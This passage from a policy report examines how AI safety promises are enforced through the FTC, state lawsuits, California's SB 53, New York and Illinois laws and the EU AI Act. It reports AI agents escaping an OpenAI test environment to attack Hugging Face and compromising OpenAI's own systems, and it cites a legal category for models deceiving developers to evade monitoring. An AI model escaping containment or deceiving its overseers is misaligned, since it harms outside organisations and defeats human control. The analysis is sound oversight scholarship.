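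The best precedents Kelley Drye cites are the many cases the FTC brought against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. These cases show that the agency can act on a voluntary pledge. But most of them concerned companies that had never completed their certification or had let it lapse. The FTC could check that against a list, but there is no similar list for checking whether a red-team exercise was thorough.

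Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, made a different argument, that the promised testing and reporting would generate documents the FTC could use as evidence. Nonnecke also thought that a law requiring companies to disclose the same information might violate the First Amendment, as a Maryland law on political advertising had. Promises have an advantage here, because a company that volunteers a statement can't easily complain that the government compelled it. However, six days before the essay appeared, Tech Brew (2023) reported that Nonnecke didn't expect much from the commitments.

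There is no public record of the FTC bringing a case over the 2023 commitments. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reviews the agency's recent AI cases, none of which involves the commitments. The prediction was right that the agency has the power to act, but so far the agency has not used that power as predicted.

Under its present chair, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has continued to act against false claims about AI. It finalised an order against Workado, which had overstated how well its software could detect AI-written text. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on AI systems that steer users away from accurate answers without telling them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the proposal cites AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they have led consumers to expect. The same reasoning could apply to the companies' safety claims.

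But the administration has also told the FTC to drop theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, because it objected to punishing a company for what users might do with its tool. The cases DiResta describes mostly involve a buyer who paid for something that didn't work as advertised, and none involves a danger to bystanders.

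The security incidents of summer 2026 may change this. The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the accord, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as reported in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had opened the investigation that summer, so the accord can't have prompted it. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It requested information about incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. An agency would want both if it planned to compare what companies said about safety with what they did.

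A settlement over safety claims is therefore plausible. A case based on the 2023 text still seems unlikely, partly because the recent failures occurred in containing models during testing, and the text contains no promise to do that. The companies' own, more detailed statements would be a better basis for a case.

### State law and California's complaint

State attorneys general have powers close to the FTC's and can usually seek penalties for a first violation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users, named its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing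 of pelvic mesh. The total was that large because the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications as separate violations.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The agents had escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

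California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on OpenAI's public safety promises and partly on duties that would apply without them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and tested models in secure "sandboxes" meant to stop them getting out. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, which would make those assurances misleading. The opening allegations focus on these statements about OpenAI's own testing, rather than on its commitments to the White House or at Seoul.

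Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. This is another broken promise if OpenAI published those policies. If it kept them private, nobody relied on them, but they could still help show that OpenAI knew what careful testing required.

The other part of the case is public nuisance, an old area of law that covers interference with rights the whole community shares. Bonta has to prove that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, but he does not need to rely on its statements. Nuisance fits the facts better in one respect, because Hugging Face was a victim rather than a misled customer, and its servers would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had never written about safety. But courts differ widely on how far nuisance extends. A California appeal court accepted a nuisance claim against lead paint makers in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an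 opioid maker in 2021.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger, and to award penalties, restitution and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the roughly 80 occasions on which OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum penalty would be about $400,000. The order could matter more than the money because it would turn an assurance about monitoring into a binding obligation, and a judge could punish OpenAI for ignoring it.

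Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and safeguards OpenAI has produced since July. The complaint about uneven treatment is fair, but it is a weak defence to a charge of misleading people. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

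Private groups can use the same California law if they have lost money or property, though they can't collect penalties. In November four non-profits, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. It then cites the developers' warnings about catastrophe and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Using the warnings as evidence is a little worrying, because it could give companies a reason to be less open about danger.

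### Promises to investors

Securities law gives companies the opposite incentive by rewarding them for disclosing risks. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic filed an amended registration statement, the document a company must give the SEC before selling shares to the public. The non-profits quote the statement's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. An investor who read that would struggle to claim later that Anthropic had hidden the danger.

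If such a document contains a materially false safety promise, investors who buy shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply to initial public offerings. In suits over other statements, such as a blog post that moved the share price, investors normally have to prove that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

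Courts and regulators would again treat the two example promises differently. A statement that a developer had tested every model for biological risk would be concrete, like the claims in Boeing's case. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. "We empower our safety teams" looks more like Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which the company's chief executive broke. In 2017 a federal appeal court called the code aspirational and dismissed the investors' claim.

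Securities law protects people who bought shares. If a developer skips a test it had promised to run and its model helps someone make a pathogen, shareholders may recover part of their losses, but anyone who caught the disease would have to sue on other legal grounds.

### Promises written into contracts

A contract normally requires an exchange. The companies that made the 2023 commitments received nothing definite in return and gave nobody a right to demand performance, so a court would probably not find that a contract existed. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't change much, since the government took on no duties there either.

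A voluntary promise can become enforceable if it is repeated in a contract. For example, a bank could license a model on condition that the developer has tested it for biological risk. If the developer hasn't, the bank could probably end the deal, but its damages might be close to zero because the missing test cost it nothing. The federal government has stronger remedies as a customer. Under the False Claims Act, it can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly obtains payment through a false claim, and a whistleblower can start the case and share the proceeds.

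California has already obtained one agreement of this kind. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Politico reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement is roughly the promise "we will empower our safety teams", but it names a body, defines its job and entitles someone to complain. OpenAI accepted these terms when it needed the state's clearance, which gave Bonta more leverage than the White House had in 2023. Even so, the caption of his November complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes.

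### Pressure outside the courts

Informal pressure can work faster than lawsuits, which take years. In August, three months before California sued, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Some of this was presumably a response to bad publicity, although OpenAI has other reasons to act, since its agents have also compromised its own research systems.

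Publicity is a poor substitute for enforcement because it depends on what outsiders know. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. A company that reports every incident may also look worse than a rival that reports none. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states pressing the company for answers, but a company can easily ignore a demand without a subpoena. Subpoenas also have limits. Bonta says OpenAI answered his with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

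Staff know more than journalists, and their departures can hurt a company that depends on scarce specialists. Jan Leike co-led the team that was supposed to get 20% of OpenAI's computing power. When he resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI set up a new safety committee later that month. But staff don't always push for more oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and it agreed within days.

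The government has the strongest informal tools. It can stop buying a company's products, exclude it from meetings or restrict its exports. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Here the government used the loss of contracts to punish a company for keeping safety restrictions. OpenAI's president, by contrast, was at the White House to sign the accord ten weeks after his company disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

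Export controls, which affected Anthropic's models in June 2026, are also an imprecise way to enforce voluntary promises. They restrict who may receive a technology, usually on national security grounds, and officials can impose them on a company that has kept all its promises. The main US export control statute exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court.

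The Super Intelligence Force, which follows up on the accord, has made informal pressure harder to distinguish from legal pressure. Curi reported that in October, in response to what officials called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, the task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. The announcement doesn't create a legal duty by itself. But Ferguson helps lead both the task force and the FTC, which sent its subpoenas the following week, so a company would be unwise to treat the request as optional.

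Some of this pressure counts as enforcement if enforcement just means that an outsider can make a company comply. It may well get companies to act faster than a $2,500 penalty would. But companies can't predict it, because no published rule ties specific breaches to specific consequences, and what happened in 2026 gives them little reason to think it is even-handed. A developer deciding whether to delay a launch for another month of testing would have to guess whether officials would notice a broken promise, whether they would care, and how good the company's relations with the White House would be at the time. The task force could reduce the guesswork by publishing what it considers "inadequate corrective action" and what will happen to any of the six signatories that is guilty of it.

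## How binding frontier AI laws are enforced

A statute can remove some of the uncertainty about enforcement by stating the duty, the enforcer and the maximum penalty in advance. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier AI developers, and the EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The enforcement record is short because California's law took effect in January 2026 and the EU has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026.

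### Four laws side by side

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's SB 53, so the three overlap heavily. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) for the text of the California law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for the amended New York law, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) for the Illinois law, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* for the EU's fines.

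| | California: SB 53, as enacted | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before | Same | Same | Companies offering a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; make no misleading safety claims | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure and document it |
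| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services supervises | Attorney general; the state's emergency agency also receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
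| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

The operations are the arithmetic steps a company uses to train a model, and their number is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to assess systemic risks in Europe but would have no obligations under the three state laws. A weakness of counting operations is that a developer that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold falls outside the law. Under SB 53, California's Department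 of Technology must recommend better definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but these take effect only if enacted.

Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalties apply only to large developers. The attorney general might be able to enforce these duties against smaller ones through California's Unfair Competition Law.

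New York's law changed the most before it took effect. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after reaching a deal with legislators to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law into line with SB 53, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines by 90%.

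The EU also amended its AI Act. A package called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). TechStory reported that the package didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding

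Before 2026, a developer in California could publish a safety framework, ignore it, and answer only to its critics and conceivably the FTC. SB 53 changes this without telling the company how safe its models must be. It works in five steps:

1. A large developer writes a framework. It has to cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses the content. It might write that outside specialists will repeat any test suggesting that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.
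2. The company publishes the framework on its website. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.
3. The company follows the framework. The statute's verbs are "write, implement, comply with" and publish, so the company now has a legal duty to bring in the outside specialists.
4. When it releases a new model, the company publishes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. It also sends the state regular confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.
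5. If the company skips the outside specialists, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation in itself.

If a company skips a test that its safety framework requires, California's attorney general has to show only what the framework required and what the company did. A deception case would also require showing that the missing test mattered to consumers, which is the hardest part to prove. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are a separate violation, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

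The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

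A developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore lawfully drop outside testing before a launch, but it must then disclose this publicly and give a reason. Because the deadline runs from the change, the published framework could be out of date for a few weeks.

Developers also have an incentive to keep the rules they write for themselves vague, as they do under deception law. New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them only to describe their approach. No court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

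*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends this design, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, agrees that companies hold much of the expertise. It describes SB 53 as trusting them to design their safety practices while government verifies their claims. The law provides limited means of verification, though. California receives documents and can investigate, but SB 53 gives no agency a right to test a model. The report calls for stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject from both industry and government.

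### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation is about the framework that OpenAI published in May. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI wrote that it would assess each new model for four risks and give it a tier from one to three for each:

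- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their safety reports assigned no tiers and had no sections corresponding to the four risks. They instead used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, under which Astra received the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project says that this framework includes no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

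OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the May document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This defence is plausible for cyber risk, since OpenAI did publish an assessment, only on a different scale. It is weaker for loss of control. If the May document is the framework that SB 53 requires, OpenAI appears not to have followed it. If the Preparedness Framework is the binding one, and the Midas Project describes it correctly, that framework seems to omit a risk that the statute explicitly mentions. OpenAI might also have assigned the tiers privately, in which case it followed its framework but still owed the public a summary of the results. OpenAI has a stronger case on manipulation, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't clearly include it.

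The Midas Project can't enforce SB 53 in court itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI two months later was about the Hugging Face attack, and its caption doesn't cite SB 53. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million under SB 53. Counting each missing tier as a violation would raise the maximum to $12 million.

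The dispute shows what a binding framework changes. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules but then have to follow them. OpenAI would have lost a point on a scorecard for the same omission under the 2023 commitments, while under SB 53 an official with subpoena powers can ask whether the tiers exist.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53

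SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law makes developers report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, in the sense above, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
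- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No injuries came to light after the July attack, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the first three reporting criteria don't apply. The fourth is debatable. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and someone would also have to show that the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state considered the attack below the reporting threshold, though OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

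Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. He has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Companies could still have argued about what increases a risk, but a company in doubt would have had more reason to report than under SB 53.

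On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Its main request is to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

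The new definition would have a greater effect than the extension to earlier stages of development. SB 53 already has some rules for unreleased models, since frameworks must cover internal use and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The July attack fell outside the law mainly because it did too little harm.

OpenAI's definition is narrow. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers and deleted its public website might not count, because it would have compromised nothing confidential. An agent that took over OpenAI's own research computers, as some did that summer, would not count either. Still, OpenAI was asking for a duty that would have applied to its own recent conduct. It may also have seen an advantage in proposing the wording before legislators chose something broader.

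Every year from January 2027, California must publish anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report should give some idea of how many episodes like OpenAI's meet the statutory definition.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies to the same four kinds of incident. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack in 2027 would probably not trigger it either.

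The office in the Department of Financial Services is the more useful addition. It can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements, so it may be able to close some gaps without another vote in the legislature. Large developers must share its running costs. They can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies the company, its major owners and people officials can contact. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day.

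Illinois went further than either state by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, twelve weeks before six companies promised Donald Trump that they would hire auditors. For any of these companies large enough to fall under the Illinois law, the promise partly means starting a year early on audits that the law will require from 2028. This makes the promise a little less impressive as a voluntary act, but the earlier start is still useful.

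The Illinois audits fill several of the accord's gaps. A developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the parts of its framework that it redacted from the public version. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated and how good its internal controls are. The auditor must also explain how it handles conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

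But the company still hires the auditor, who checks whether the company follows the framework it wrote. A control that works as designed but is too weak can therefore pass an audit in Illinois as easily as under the accord.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Senate negotiators have discussed overriding it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in July that there had been no federal challenge to the California or New York law, but thought the Illinois law might be more exposed because of its audit requirement. The Illinois law lets developers follow a federal standard instead, if that standard also covers risk assessment and independent audits.

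### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, to document the model, help the businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act defines these duties broadly and doesn't specify, for instance, how much testing makes an evaluation adequate.

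The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs that chapter writes its own framework, as under SB 53, but the Code prescribes more of the content and the AI Office can see the framework. The company also sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. It normally has to use independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model is as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified.

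The Code is also more specific about incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. In Europe, a signatory may therefore have to report a cyberattack by a model even if nobody is injured.

The Code is a form of co-regulation, though the companies had less control over its text than they had over the White House accord. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign still has to meet the duties in the Act.

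Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Microsoft also signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The European Commission wrote in a public Q&A that most relevant providers had signed.

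Signing the Code mainly changes how a company shows that it complies with the Act. The AI Office compares a signatory's conduct with the Code, so the company knows fairly well what to prepare. A company that hasn't signed has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that it may face more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But a signatory that skipped its evaluations would still be in breach of the Act, as would a non-signatory such as Meta.

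Meta rejected the EU Code, which had a regulator behind it, but its chief executive wrote the first draft of the White House accord, which had none. Kaplan's complaint about the Code's scope may have been sincere, and the accord is far shorter and easier to accept. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if companies care more about who can penalise them than about whether a document is called voluntary.

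### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand information, access models to evaluate them, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company and to use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

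The AI Office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, described the approach before August as very cooperative.

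The Commission announced on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Some developers received none. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said this was because officials had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

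The Commission's public language then became sharper on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that officials had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the requests covered security,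 outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the escapes. But the Act's preamble calls for providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and a risk can begin in testing. The answer may depend on whether the agents ran on models already on sale in the EU. If the lawyers are right, the AI Act might exclude the July attack because it happened before the model was on the market, regardless of how much harm it did, whereas SB 53 excluded it because it did too little harm.

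No fine, restriction or recall under these rules had become public by early December. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, especially because a company can contest each step.

### Weak duties and few inspectors

A law with weak duties, or with too few people to enforce it, may achieve no more than a promise. The duties in SB 53 are weak. California's legislators wrote in the law that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. SB 53 also does not include the Seoul promise to hold back models that exceed a risk threshold. If a company puts that promise in its framework, SB 53 makes it enforceable, which gives a company worried about liability a reason to leave it out.

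The fines are also low. Suppose a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion can gain $5 million by skipping a test and launching a week early, and regulators discover one such breach in ten. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, so it is a tenth of the full fine.

| Law | Largest fine for one breach | Expected fine | Gain from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|
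| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $5 million |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 | $5 million |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | $30 million | $5 million |

Even if California discovered every breach, the company in this example would still come out $4 million ahead. The EU could deter it even if it caught only one breach in ten. These are maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose, but an EU fine a sixth as large would still match the gain. Publicity can also deter companies. A company about to sell shares may care more about a public finding that it broke a safety law than about a $1 million fine.

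The EU has few staff to enforce its rules. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If all 40 worked on the requests sent by September, there would be little more than one official for each company. The shortage is less severe than this suggests, because not all the recipients make the most advanced models and the AI Office can call on outside scientists. But officials will still depend heavily on what developers tell them when judging whether a test was thorough.

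Whistleblowers can partly make up for a lack of inspectors. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

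Even a weak law applies to companies that would rather not take part. Meta has to answer the AI Office although it rejected the Code, and Microsoft and Amazon have legal duties in Europe although neither signed the accord. But a weak law may change little about how carefully a company tests its models, and there is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has made any model safer.

A law also lets officials require companies to answer their questions. When OpenAI and Anthropic offered documents they had chosen themselves, the AI Office could reject them as inadequate and demand more, and it can fine a company for refusal alone. Under the voluntary White House commitments of 2023, Inflection AI could leave a journalist's questions unanswered without penalty.

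## Credibility when a promise becomes costly

A company can follow its own rules for years and then stop when they start to cost it a lot. A safety promise is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it under pressure. AI developers usually make such promises long before they have to act on them. In 2023, a company could promise to hold back a dangerous model before it had one. By the time it has one, it will have spent heavily on it, and a rival may be about to launch something similar. Even executives who made the promise sincerely may then decide to release the model.

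### The power to bind yourself

The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, and probably means it, but both know that he will have no reason to stay silent once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then retaliate if the victim talked, which makes the promise believable.

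Schelling made a similar point about companies. Legal textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right helps a company borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People expect the government to want to protect the houses once they are built, so they ignore the announcement and build.

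### A promise in numbers

Suppose an AI company promises to test every new model for eight weeks before release. When it makes the promise, it has no close rivals, and skipping the tests would gain it only 2 units of profit. There is a 0.5 chance that outsiders would find out, and the damage to its reputation would then cost it 6. The expected loss is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is more than the gain, so the company intends to keep its promise and can truthfully say so.

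Two years later a rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would gain the company 10. The expected loss is still 3, so the company skips them. Better monitoring alone would not change that decision, because even certain exposure would raise the expected loss only to 6. If exposure were certain and the law added a penalty of 5, the loss would be 11, and the company would do better by running the tests.

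| Situation | Gain from breaking the promise | Expected loss | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it promises; 50% chance of exposure | 2 | 3 | Keeps it |
| Two years later; 50% chance of exposure | 10 | 3 | Breaks it |
| Two years later; certain exposure | 10 | 6 | Breaks it |
| Two years later; certain exposure and a penalty of 5 | 10 | 11 | Keeps it |
| Two years later; 50% chance of exposure and a penalty of 5 | 10 | 5.5 | Breaks it |

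The last row matters because a legislature can write a penalty into law without giving anyone the means to detect a breach. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 14 to change the company's decision.

These figures leave out conscience. If breaking their word would feel to the executives like a loss of 8, they would keep the promise even with a 50% chance of exposure and no law. But outsiders can't observe how strongly executives feel about keeping their word, and executives who felt nothing could make the same promise.

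Game theorists call such a speech cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Cheap talk can be useful when both sides want the same thing, as when a friend tells you which entrance is open. It is much less useful when the speaker benefits from being believed whether or not the message is true. A costly signal is more informative if it costs more for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can infer something about a worker's ability from a difficult degree even if the degree teaches nothing, because less able people find it harder to complete.

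Companies have some reasons to keep their public promises about safety even when they would rather abandon them. A reader replying to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, who reported experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, listed three. A company that abandons a commitment looks hypocritical to the public, to regulators and to its own staff. It may also face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. Finally, large organisations find it easier to create teams and procedures than to dismantle them. This third reason could restrain a company even where monitoring is poor, because it doesn't depend on outsiders finding anything out, although a determined chief executive can still close a team.

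### Anthropic's promise to pause

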